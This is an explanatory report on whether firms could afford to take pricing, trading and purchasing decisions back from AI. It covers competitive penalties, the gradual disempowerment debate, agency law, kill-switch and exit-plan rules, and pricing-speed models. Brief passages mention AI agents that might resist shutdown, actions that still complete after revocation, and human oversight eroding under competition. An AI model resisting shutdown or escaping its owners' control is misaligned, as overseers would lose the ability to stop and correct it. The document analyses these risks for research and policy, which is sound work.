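# Why firms may be unable to take economic decisions back from AI: competitive costs and the evidence from automated markets

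## The claim that firms cannot afford to take decisions back from AI

Economic delegation means letting software or an AI agent make or carry out a firm's decisions on prices, trades, purchases or stock. Much of it is routine. A filling station lets a program change its pump prices several times a day. An investment firm gives a trading program an account and a spending limit. A supermarket's stock system orders more milk when the count on the shelf drops, and no buyer looks at the order. In each case, the firm keeps the right to switch the program off and decide by hand again. Some writers on the risks of AI doubt that this right will remain useful, because a firm that gives up automated decisions while its rivals keep theirs could lose too much money to them for switching back to be practical.

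What staff would have to do if a firm took decisions back depends on the kind of system it had been using. If the system followed a fixed rule, such as "match the cheapest station within five miles, but never sell below cost", a person wrote that rule and people could still follow it, only more slowly. A learning algorithm adjusts its own behaviour as sales or market data come in, and often nobody at the firm can put its policy into words, so staff who took over would have to form their own judgement. An AI agent that runs on a language model (a system that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) is given a goal in plain words, then works out the steps and carries them out. It can look for suppliers, compare their offers, write to them and place the order, so it covers the parts of a buyer's job that require discretion as well as the arithmetic. *Intelligent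 AI Delegation* (2026) sorts delegation by how much authority is transferred, from calls to simple subroutines, which barely count as delegation, to agents with full autonomy, which can pursue sub-goals without explicit checks. Most of the worry is about agents, but most of the evidence from real markets concerns rules and learning algorithms, which have been in commercial use for much longer.

Delegation also differs from giving something away. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let an automated proxy use their accounts, makes revocability part of the definition. If the user cannot withdraw the authority, the arrangement begins to resemble a transfer of the account. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times, after which its authority lapses automatically. Such designs secure formal revocability,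 the legal and contractual right to end a delegation. They may also help with technical revocability, meaning that the system actually stops on command. They do not secure effective revocability, the ability to end a delegation and remain in business on acceptable terms. If Alice's mandate lapses on a Friday and every competing trader renews theirs, she is free to trade by hand on Monday, but she may lose money for as long as she does.

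### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Delegation gives a firm an advantage, through lower costs, faster reactions or better decisions.
2. Rivals adopt it too.
3. A firm that then withdraws alone pays a competitive penalty: the profit it loses to rivals because it has withdrawn and they have not.
4. The penalty exceeds what the firm can bear.
5. The firms cannot agree to withdraw together.
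6. So the right to revoke goes unused, although every firm still holds it.

Few people dispute that delegating decisions to AI can be profitable, or that rivals copy profitable practices. The claim depends on how much a firm would lose by stopping, and on firms being unable to act together. A firm might survive the loss, as many firms with higher costs than their rivals do because they have a good location, loyal customers or a unique product. Once every firm in a market has delegated, none may have an advantage over the others, but a firm that stops alone may still fall behind. Small profits from delegation across an industry therefore do not show that a firm could stop at little cost.

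Two other costs are easily confused with the competitive penalty. The first is switching cost, which is what a firm spends on rehiring, retraining and new systems when it changes over. Even a monopolist would pay it. The second is the losses of a firm that never delegated decisions to AI. These are a poor guide to what a firm would lose by withdrawing, because the firm that never delegated still has its buyers and traders. A firm that withdraws may have let them go, though it may also have saved several years of extra profit.

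*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formally models the difficulty of agreeing to hold back in a related case, the replacement of workers. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving in labour costs. The displaced worker then spends less, but in a market of *N* firms each firm bears only 1/*N* of that lost demand. As long as the saving exceeds this share, some automation is profitable whatever rivals do, and firms can end up automating beyond the level that would maximise their joint profit. No voluntary agreement to hold back is self-enforcing, because each signatory gains by breaking it. Of the six policies compared in the paper, only a tax on each automated task, equal to the demand loss that the firm ignores, brings firms to the joint optimum.

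The model gives less support to the idea of a competitive penalty. In its basic version, every firm sells the same quantity at the same price, so a firm that holds back on adoption misses out on a saving but loses no customers to its rivals. The firms also choose only once, all at the same time, so none can adopt first and withdraw later.

### Competitive pressure and the loss of human skills

The best-known version of this argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. They expect firms to then face intense pressure to hand over authority as well as tasks. A company that kept strict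 human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to companies willing to cede control, and might become uncompetitive.

This is a hedged forecast that compares firms that give AI control with firms that decline to. The passage does not discuss a company that has already handed over its purchasing and now wants it back, so the step from "firms must adopt" to "firms cannot withdraw" needs support from elsewhere.

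Some of that support comes from another incentive on the same list, anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect a machine to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it, individuals stop learning it, and the money goes into AI instead. Human skills decline before the automation is complete, which makes the automation more likely and more necessary. A firm that wanted to return to human buyers after some years of this might have none left on staff and find few to hire. Rebuilding the team is a switching cost, and a firm with rivals also suffers the competitive penalty for as long as the rebuilding takes.

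Laws create part of the advantage of delegating decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems faced few equivalent costs when they were writing. A government could narrow that gap, and so reduce the penalty for taking decisions back, without ordering anyone to stop using AI.

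The single firm matters to the paper's argument because most firms may end up in the same position. The paper argues that the economy serves people tolerably well because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. People steer production deliberately when they strike or boycott, but they have far more influence through ordinary purchases and work. When the paper was written, software had taken over only a small share of these choices, in product recommendation, trading and logistics. The paper foresees a growing role for AI in hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. In the milder outcome, people stay rich in absolute terms, through capital or redistribution, but have less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, they compete with machines for land and energy, and financial markets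 move too quickly for them to take part.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the claim with a hypothetical example. A financial firm's AI trading systems outcompete human traders, and its competitors follow. When corporate boards later try to change direction against their AIs' advice, their share prices plummet. Investors rather than rivals inflict this damage, and they do so because the AI had the better strategy. Boards have always run the same risk when they overrule good advice from human advisers.

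*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary, spells out a premise that Kulveit and colleagues left implicit: owners will increasingly set up AI systems to run on their own, because supervision reduces efficiency, and owners who refuse will lose to those who do not. This could happen without the systems disobeying anyone or conspiring. On this view, compulsory human sign-off would help little, since a reviewer who argues with the AI and delays the work is likely to lose their job.

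### Owners who keep the money

The fullest reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that even if human wages disappear, people will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers could push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50%. The paper accepts that wealth may end up in very few hands, but treats this as a different danger from the disempowerment of everybody. Its guess is that everybody being disempowered while AI systems do as people intend is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems that do not do as people intend.

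The same post disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that AI that reliably served their interests might increase their effective control of a situation. It adds that problems that build up slowly leave time to respond, with better AI to help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the compatible argument that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A shopkeeper, for example, may care about the shop's margin, its reputation and staying within the law, but not about who sets the price of milk.

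However, the reply does not rebut the claim that owners give up oversight to stay competitive. It says that an owner could compete, and stay rich, by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible with no oversight at all. Both sides can therefore accept that a firm would find it expensive to take decisions back, but they disagree about whether this is a problem.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asked when humans were ever in control. He expects cheap and widely copied AI, plenty of human ownership and lasting checks and balances, and he found no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* answers that the argument for disempowerment never depended on collusion, and that people can own a system without controlling it. In the decentralised future Cowen expects, many independent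 owners would be unlikely to act together against the public, but they would also struggle to arrange a collective withdrawal, in which all competing firms stop or reduce their use of AI together.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on governments to protect people's interests. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues similarly that states can tax and redistribute the assets of AI-run companies while people keep the vote and the power to regulate. Kulveit objected in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property and taxation both depend on a state to enforce them, so the solution leaves people relying on the state. He added that people may have little say over money collected in their name. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could set and spend the duties its forerunners collected, but the king today has little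 say over its revenue. Another commenter replied that English kings lost their powers through rebellion and the threat of it, rather than through a quiet drift.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also used the royal analogy when he spoke to Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He compared owners to the English landed aristocracy as well, which owned the land but missed most of the new industrial wealth. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not go on collecting some small rent forever. The historical parallels make it conceivable that owners would lose control, but they don't show how likely this is, and none of them concerns a firm that tried to reverse a delegation.

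### Contented or trapped

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a follow-up supporting the paper, argues that personal AI assistants would not restore the balance of power, because companies and states would have stronger ones and coordinate them better. In a comment, a reader asked why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. This is even harder to explain for a single firm, because an owner who profits from delegating decisions has no obvious reason to want them back.

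A firm might want to take decisions back from AI for several reasons. A retailer may fear that its pricing software will learn to keep prices up in step with a competitor's, and that a court will hold the retailer responsible. A manufacturer may want to keep people who can buy steel when the system fails. Firms may also see that they would all earn more if they all held back, as in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. An owner who has such a reason, but leaves the decisions with AI only because rivals would otherwise take the business, is trapped. If the owner has no such reason and is content with the arrangement, the unused right to revoke it is no more worrying than the unused right to return to paper ledgers.

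A firm that is content to leave decisions to AI and a firm that cannot afford to take them back look the same from outside. Both keep the software running, renew the contract and report that it works well. The fact that nobody has revoked a delegation therefore doesn't show by itself whether firms could. Kulveit and colleagues propose to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. These figures would be useful for measuring how far delegation has spread, but they would not distinguish contented owners from trapped ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for society as a whole. Permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it, so dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify.

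Whether an owner is trapped or content to delegate depends on what the owner would do if taking decisions back carried no competitive penalty. An owner looks trapped if it keeps delegating while asking for an industry-wide limit, or if it takes back some decisions at a visible loss. If a ban stops all firms from delegating and they resume as soon as it ends, the simpler explanation is that they were content to delegate, though a trapped firm would also resume once it saw the others do so.

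The view that automation is harmless if nobody wants to reverse it has merit, and it fits most of the software that firms already use. But it assumes that only the owner's satisfaction matters, and customers who pay higher prices might disagree. An owner who is satisfied now may also want to reverse the automation in ten years, when the people who knew how to do the work have retired.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

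| Kind of evidence | Premise it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | A lone withdrawal brings a penalty; firms cannot agree to stop | The result depends on the assumptions, and the size of the penalty in a real firm stays open |
| Experiments with human and automated decisions | Delegation gives an advantage | A gain from adopting is not yet a loss from withdrawing, least of all where the experiment has no rivals |
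| Observed markets | Delegation gives an advantage; rivals adopt it | The usual comparison is between adopters and non-adopters |
| Forced withdrawals | Firms can stop together if a law or an outage makes them | Rivals stop too, so the competitive penalty largely drops out |
| Company histories | The penalty exceeds what a firm can bear | Single cases, usually with several causes of failure or survival |
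| Statistics on adoption and abandonment | Rivals adopt; some firms stop and survive | The reason for stopping is often missing |

The most direct test of the competitive penalty would be a firm that delegated decisions, took them back while its rivals kept delegating, and left accounts detailed enough to separate its lost business from its switching costs. Better-known cases tend to be different. People Express, an American discount airline of the 1980s, did not have the software its larger rivals used to ration cheap seats, so it had not delegated those decisions and could not take them back.

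## The right to revoke and the ability to revoke

A firm that delegates decisions to software usually has the legal power to take them back. Under the common law of agency, a principal (the person or firm an agent acts for) can end the agent's authority by telling the agent so. Kolt (2026) applies agency law to AI in *Governing AI Agents* and treats this power as one of the basic remedies against an agent who behaves badly. The principal has it even if a contract promised the agent a longer term. A supermarket that dismisses its buying agent six months early may owe damages, but the agent still loses the authority to buy for the supermarket.

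The main exception is a power given as security. Suppose a wholesaler lends a shop $50,000, and the shop authorises the wholesaler to sell its delivery van if the loan goes unpaid. The shop can't revoke that authority while it owes the money, because the power exists to protect the wholesaler. Ordinary pricing or purchasing software falls outside the exception because it acts for the firm and doesn't secure a debt. A lender could conceivably bring software within the exception by making a loan conditional on the right to manage the borrower's stock through the lender's own system until repayment.

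Agency law applies to software only by analogy. Kolt quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the subject, whose definition requires an agent to be a person. That includes companies and government bodies but not, on the usual reading, computer programs. A firm therefore stops using a pricing program by switching it off and, if a vendor supplied it, ending the licence, rather than by dismissing an agent. The notice period in the licence may matter more than agency law.

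A firm may also remain liable for an agent's actions for a while after revoking its authority. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to outsiders who deal with it in good faith and have not heard that its authority has ended. If a manufacturer revokes its purchasing agent's authority at noon and the agent, still running, orders steel five minutes later, the manufacturer may have to pay for the steel. Ordinary notice is too slow for an agent that deals with thousands of suppliers. Blycha and colleagues propose a shared register of agents, with software at each supplier that would refuse an agent's orders once it received notice of the revocation.

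### Duties to build in a stop

The EU's AI Act regulates design as well as legal rights, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to build these systems so that overseers can decide not to use them in a particular situation, can disregard, override or reverse their output, and can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

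Most of the delegation discussed here falls outside this rule. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not setting the price of milk or buying steel. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the new start dates for the high-risk duties are December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

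Trading firms have more specific duties. Under the EU's MiFID II rules for financial markets, which the UK copied into its own law, *Article 12 Kill functionality* requires an investment firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it connects to, as an emergency measure. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client was responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, was asked whether this meant a single button for all types of asset. Its answer, *Kill functionality* (2017), restated the duty as the ability to cancel any or all outstanding orders at once. As a backup, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to cancel a member's orders on request if the member has a technical fault and can't delete them itself.

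American regulation intervenes earlier. The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mainly requires brokers to block bad orders before they reach an exchange, though it is sometimes described as a kill-switch rule. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of the Commission's staff, a broker must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous or duplicated. Sending a bad order and cancelling it a moment later does not comply. The broker must generally keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. According to the adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), brokers must also restrict their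 trading systems to authorised people and ensure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, suggests in *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) that firms have a way to disable an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps". It also suggests that they archive old versions of their code and keep a basic summary of each strategy's purpose, so that supervisors can understand it without reading the code. These records would make it easier for a firm to return to an earlier system or explain the strategy to a human trader. These are suggestions, and some firms fail to meet even the binding market access rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its findings, lists firms that failed to set reasonable order limits.

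The Market Access Rule covers orders that people type as well as those that algorithms generate. SEC staff accept manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand, such as those a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person. If an electronic system is involved in executing the trade, the checks must be automated. A broker that took its trading decisions back from algorithms would therefore still need software to check its human traders' orders.

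All these trading rules deal with faults and emergencies. If a firm uses its kill switch at 11 a.m., its unexecuted orders are cancelled, but it still owns the shares it bought at 10, and someone has to decide whether to sell them. The rules allow the firm to restart the algorithm that afternoon, and they don't address how the firm would make money if it never restarted it.

Technical revocability can fail even if the software does not resist. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that leaves a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider before its owner shuts it down. The owner gets confirmation of the cancellation, withdraws the agent's credential (the digital key that lets it act) and sees the program exit, but a remote worker process can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a binding transaction.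 In tests without a real provider, a scheduled action still went through when the owner only cancelled the task. It also went through when the owner retired the agent's authority but the receiving system had no barrier against orders issued under it. The receiving system rejected the action when the owner had retired the authority and the barrier was in place. Kolt adds that some agents might resist being shut down, which would be a harder engineering problem.

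### What a firm can afford to lose

A firm can have every one of these powers and find them too expensive to use. In discussing how principals control agents, Kolt observes that it may be "costly or impractical" to terminate an AI agent in a high-stakes setting where doing so would cause significant economic losses. An employer can withhold a careless buyer's bonus or sue one who steals, but software does not value money or freedom by default, so these penalties have no obvious effect on it. This makes termination more important as a remedy, and its cost a more serious problem. However, Kolt gives no figures and the passage does not mention rivals, so the losses could come from a halted production line as easily as from customers who move to a competitor.

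The competitive penalty is the part of the loss that matters for the argument about rivals, and whether a firm can bear it depends on the firm's finances as well as on the technology. Effective revocability is therefore a matter of degree. A rough test needs five quantities:

- *P*, the firm's yearly profit while it delegates;
- *C*, the yearly competitive penalty if it withdraws;
- *S*, the one-off switching cost;
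- *R*, the reserves it can spend;
- *T*, the number of years it must stay withdrawn.

The firm can afford to withdraw if

*S* + *C* × *T* ≤ *R* + *P* × *T*.

The left side is the cost of withdrawing, and the right side is the profit and reserves the firm can give up. If the penalty is no larger than the profit and the reserves cover the switching cost, the firm can stay withdrawn indefinitely. If the penalty is larger, the money runs out after (*R* − *S*) / (*C* − *P*) years.

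A grocer with yearly sales of $100m, a profit of $2m and reserves of $4m could survive a penalty of 1% of sales, which would halve its profit. A penalty of 3% would turn the profit into a loss of $1m a year. The reserves would cover that loss for four years, or for two if the grocer also had to spend $2m on recruitment and new systems at the start. A firm with the same sales and a 20% margin would pay the same 3% and still earn $17m a year.

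The penalty in this example is a loss of profit, which is smaller than the loss of sales behind it. When shoppers leave, the grocer no longer pays for the food they would have bought. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, and its rent and wages stay the same, it has to lose $12m of sales before its profit falls by $3m. So if a study finds that a firm's sales fell by 3% after some change, that loss is much milder than the 3% penalty in the example.

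The test is generous in assuming that the grocer can give up all its profit, since owners and lenders may not agree. If they insist on $1m a year, the grocer can just bear the 1% penalty, but the 3% penalty drains its reserves by $2m a year and exhausts them in two years instead of four. A family that owns its shop outright might accept ten years of low profit that a heavily indebted chain could not, so "acceptable terms" differ between the two even if they use identical software.

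A constant penalty is also a simplification. Suppose the penalty starts at 1% of sales and rises by one percentage point a year, because rivals keep improving their software and shoppers who leave don't return. If the owners take the $1m profit in the first year, the grocer breaks even in the second, loses $1m in the third and $2m in the fourth, and runs out of money during the fifth. The penalty could also shrink as the new buyers gain experience. It might even be negative from the start, if the software was worse than the people it replaced and the grocer hadn't checked.

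Firms seldom know in advance how large a penalty they would face for taking decisions back. A grocer that expects a 3% penalty will keep delegating even if the true penalty is 1%. It could get a better estimate by taking decisions back in five of its fifty shops, or for fresh bread only, and comparing the results. Blycha and colleagues similarly suggest narrowing what the agent may do, instead of revoking all its authority, when a full stop would cost too much. They also suggest that contracts settle in advance who bears the losses. This could work between a firm and its supplier, but it cannot recover the customers the firm loses to a rival in the meantime.

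### Separating the competitive penalty from other costs

Rivals are only one reason why a firm might find withdrawal expensive. The competitive penalty is the difference between what the firm would lose by withdrawing alone and what it would lose if its rivals withdrew on the same day. Any loss the firm would suffer in both cases has some other cause, such as switching costs.

Some losses combine a switching cost with a competitive penalty. Suppose the grocer's new buyers order too little bread for six months while they learn the job. Even a monopolist would lose some sales this way, and that part of the loss is a switching cost. But some of the grocer's shoppers will also try the supermarket across the road and stay there. Fewer would move if that supermarket also had inexperienced buyers and empty shelves, so the loss from their leaving is partly a competitive penalty. The grocer's accounts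 would show only a single fall in profit, so a researcher would need to know where the shoppers went to tell the two parts apart.

The loss of staff skills is harder to classify, because other firms can contribute to it. If every grocer in a region stopped training buyers ten years ago, a grocer that wants them back must pay high salaries to the few who remain. The extra pay is a switching cost, although the rivals' decision to automate helped to create the shortage. If all the grocers withdrew together, the competitive penalty would disappear, but they would compete for the same few buyers and salaries would rise further. A policy of coordinated withdrawal could fail for this reason.

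Dependence on a vendor can also keep a firm from leaving when its rivals pose no threat. *Delegation Rights* analyses a related problem between online platforms and the people who use AI agents on them. Once users and agent providers have invested in workflows that suit a single platform, the platform can threaten to exclude them or take a larger share of the gains. Users and providers foresee this and invest less. Similarly, a vendor of pricing software could raise its yearly fee by $500,000 if it knew the grocer would have to spend $2m to leave. The grocer might escape by switching vendors, but it would still be delegating its pricing. If switching vendors solves the problem, the firm was dependent on its vendor, and its rivals may have posed no threat.

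Changing vendors does not solve the problem if the software is good because it uses data from the vendor's other customers. Suppose a vendor forecasts demand for bread from the sales of 200 grocers, and no other vendor has comparable data. A grocer that leaves loses the forecasts while its rivals keep them. The vendor's data is then the source of both the grocer's dependence on the vendor and its competitive disadvantage if it leaves. A rule requiring the vendor to share its data with other vendors would end the dependence, but a grocer that went back to human judgement would still be at a disadvantage.

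### Withdrawing alone or together, briefly or for good

When firms take decisions back from AI together, they avoid most of the competitive penalty because customers have no automated rival to go to. They still face the switching costs and lose any savings from delegation, such as less wasted food or fewer hours spent on orders. Shoppers may pay for some of that loss through higher prices. Cases in which a law or an outage stopped many firms from automating these decisions at once can reveal these costs.

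An agreement to stop delegating can work even if some rivals don't join. Suppose the grocer has four equal rivals, and its penalty for withdrawing is $750,000 a year for each one that keeps delegating. If it withdraws alone, the penalty is $3m, which is more than its $2m profit, so it loses money. If two of the rivals also withdraw, the penalty falls to $1.5m and the grocer can stay withdrawn indefinitely. Real penalties may not fall in proportion to the number of rivals that withdraw, since one very efficient rival, or an online seller or foreign firm outside the agreement, might take most of the customers. Even so, a partial agreement might be enough where a firm could not afford to act alone. An agreement between competitors about how they set prices may break competition law, but legislation avoids that problem.

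The length of the withdrawal matters just as much. If going without the software costs the grocer $3m a year, one month costs $250,000. Its normal monthly profit is about $167,000, so it would lose roughly $83,000 that month, or about 2% of its reserves. During a short pause, the grocer can also keep the licence, ask existing staff to work overtime and tell customers that normal service will resume. A lasting exit requires new staff and systems, and enough income to cover the costs every year.

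Evidence from a temporary pause in using AI is easy to misread. The first month may understate the yearly loss from operating without AI, because customers take time to change their habits. It may also overstate the loss, because staff make most of their mistakes at the beginning. A trading firm that switches its algorithms off for an afternoon shows that the switch works and that it can survive that long without them, but not that it could survive much longer.

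### Exit plans in financial regulation

Financial regulators already require some firms to show that they could leave a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and data to another provider or back in-house, and test and review the plan.

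The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set similar expectations in its 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing. The statement distinguishes a planned exit, which a firm makes for commercial or strategic reasons, from a stressed exit, which follows a provider's failure or insolvency. Firms need plans for both for any material outsourcing. For stressed exits, the regulator emphasises keeping important services running but does not prescribe how.

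These rules require much more than a stop button. A bank has to work out who would do the work, where the data would go and how long the move would take. This can reveal switching costs and dependence on a vendor before they become urgent, and might also reveal missing skills if the plan relies on staff who left years ago. Regulators could ask for the same exercise wherever a firm delegates important commercial decisions, including to algorithms its own employees wrote, which DORA's rules on outside suppliers don't cover.

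However, a bank can satisfy such a plan by replacing one automated system with another. If its loan-pricing provider fails and a second provider takes over, the exit has succeeded because service continues, even though no person has taken back any decisions. This is a sensible test for a regulator worried about supplier failure, but passing it does not show whether the bank could return to human judgement.

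Even a plan that relied on people could miss the competitive penalty. Suppose the bank brought back twenty loan officers, who could price every application correctly within two days. Every client would get an answer, and the bank would meet its legal duties. But rival banks reply in a minute, so many good borrowers would accept another offer before the officers finished. A strict supervisor might treat the delay as a decline in the quality of service, but the rules don't require the bank to estimate how many borrowers it would lose. A real failure of the provider might not reveal that number either, since rivals that use the same provider would be disrupted too.

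A test of effective revocability would assume that every rival's system keeps working. The bank would separately estimate the cost of taking the decisions back and the business it would lose after three months, one year and three years, then compare the total with the profit and reserves it could give up. The estimates would be uncertain, particularly for the later years. A bank could improve them by letting loan officers price a random sample of applications and counting how many of those borrowers went elsewhere.

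## Economic models of a firm that withdraws while its rivals do not

A firm's accounts rarely show what it would earn if it went back to deciding by hand while its rivals kept their software. An economic model can provide that figure, but the figure depends on what the software does in the market. Three examples with invented numbers show how much the figure can vary. Each has two identical firms and leaves out switching costs.

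Two online travel agencies buy adverts on a search engine, and either can let software do the bidding. An agency that uses software wins the best slots from one that bids by hand. If both use it, they bid up the price of the slots and keep the same customers as before. The table gives one agency's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival delegates | Rival bids by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delegates | 8 | 12 |
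| Agent bids by hand | 5 | 10 |

An agent earns more by delegating whatever its rival does. It earns $8m instead of $5m if the rival delegates, and $12m instead of $10m if the rival does not. Both agents therefore delegate and earn $8m each, although they would earn $10m each if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that withdraws alone drops from $8m to $5m, whereas both agents gain $2m if they withdraw together. The competitive penalty is $5m, the difference between the $10m an agent earns after withdrawing if its rival has also withdrawn and the $5m it earns if the rival has not. However, whether an agent can afford to withdraw alone depends on the $3m fall in its profit.

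A prisoner's dilemma explains why firms do not withdraw, but it does not show whether they would survive if they did. In the table, an agent that withdraws alone still earns $5m a year and can stay in business. If each agent also had to pay $6m a year in rent and debt payments, every figure in the table would fall by six. Each agent's best choice would stay the same, but one that withdrew alone would lose $1m a year.

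In the next example, two online pharmacies can each use pricing software that responds to the other's prices. A price cut wins few customers if the rival's software lowers its price too, so both pharmacies cut less and prices rise.

| | Rival delegates | Rival prices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy delegates | 14 | 15 |
| Pharmacy prices by hand | 11 | 10 |

Delegating is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and a pharmacy that withdraws alone loses $3m, as the travel agent did. But it still earns $11m, more than the $10m it would earn if neither pharmacy had the software, because its rival's prices remain high. Withdrawing together would cost each pharmacy $4m. The competitive penalty is therefore negative, meaning that a pharmacy that withdraws is $1m better off if its rival keeps delegating, at customers' expense.

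Finally, two builders' merchants use software to reorder stock. It saves some waste, but most customers go to whichever yard is closer.

| | Rival delegates | Rival orders by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant delegates | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Merchant orders by hand | 9.9 | 10.0 |

A merchant that withdraws alone loses $200,000, about 2% of its profit, and half as much if its rival withdraws too. Both merchants might keep the software running for decades even though they could withdraw.

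The travel agents would have reason to ask for a ban on bidding software, while the pharmacies would have reason to oppose one on pricing software. Withdrawing alone costs a firm $3m in both trades, so a researcher could not use that figure alone to work out which trade would want a ban.

### How a slower firm can earn more

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) analyse firms that differ in how often they can change their prices. In their main example, two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each firm's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If both firms set their prices at the same time and neither can react, each charges 1, sells 1 and earns 1.

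Now suppose one firm can change its price halfway through the period, while the other has to wait for the next one. The fast firm will choose the best price against the slow firm's. Under this demand formula, that price is halfway between 1 and the slow firm's price. If the slow firm charges 1.2, the fast firm charges 1.1.

The slow firm can work this out in advance, so it has reason to charge more. A price of 1.2 would earn it only 0.96 if its rival stayed at 1, but earns it 1.08 because the rival goes up to 1.1. Undercutting also becomes less attractive. The most tempting cut, from 1.2 to 1.05, would earn the slow firm 1.10 until the rival dropped to 1.025, and 1.02 for the rest of the period. That averages 1.06, less than the 1.08 it earns by staying at 1.2. So the slow firm stops competing hard on price, the fast firm stays a little cheaper, and both charge more than they would at equal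 speed.

| | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms equally fast | 1 | 1 |
| One can react halfway through the period | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| One can react at once | 1.125 | 1.5625 |

The slower firm earns 11% less than its rival if the rival can react halfway through, and 28% less if the rival can react at once. Yet it earns 8% more in the first case, and 12.5% more in the second, than it would if both firms priced at the same speed. A manager who compared the firm's profit only with its rival's would wrongly conclude that slow pricing had lowered the firm's profit.

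The example also covers a limited form of withdrawal, in which one firm goes back to slower pricing while its rival stays fast. When both firms are fast, each earns 1. Brown and MacKay calculate that one of them would pay up to 8% of its profit to slow down, because doing so would raise its profit to 1.08. When both are slow, one would pay up to 21% of its profit to become faster. Firms free to choose would therefore end up at different speeds.

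However, the slow firm in this model sets prices just as skilfully as its rival, only less often. It has no pricing staff to pay and no changes in demand to forecast. A retailer that replaced its software with people would have to do both, and the cost could easily exceed 8% of its profit. The slower firm also needs customers who will pay more for its product. In models of trading races, the first order to arrive takes the whole trade, so a slower firm has no such customers.

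The result is different if both firms already use rules that respond to each other's prices. If each sets its price at 1 plus a third of its rival's, both charge 1.5 and earn 1.5, as much as a cartel would, and neither gains by changing its rule. This is only one possible outcome, since Brown and MacKay show that simple rules of this kind can support almost any pair of prices. They do not calculate what a firm would lose by giving up its rule, but it follows from their figures. If one firm went back to a fixed price and its rival adjusted its own rule in response, the first firm would earn 1.125, a quarter less than before. If both went back to fixed prices, each would earn 1, a third less. As with the pharmacies, a firm loses more when both withdraw than when it withdraws alone.

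### Prices at five American retailers

Brown and MacKay recorded the online prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens every hour from April 2018 to October 2019, about 3.6 million prices in all. The retailers appear in the paper's results only as A to E. Two changed prices at any hour of the week. One changed them once a day, early in the morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

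The faster retailers were cheaper. Compared with retailer A, the fastest, the same product cost about 7% more at the other hourly retailer, 10% more at the daily one, and 28% and 33% more at the two weekly ones. The fast retailers also seem to have responded to the slow ones. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, retailer A made on average 0.8 more price changes to that product than it otherwise would have, a 13% increase. The other hourly retailer made 0.3 more, a 34% increase.

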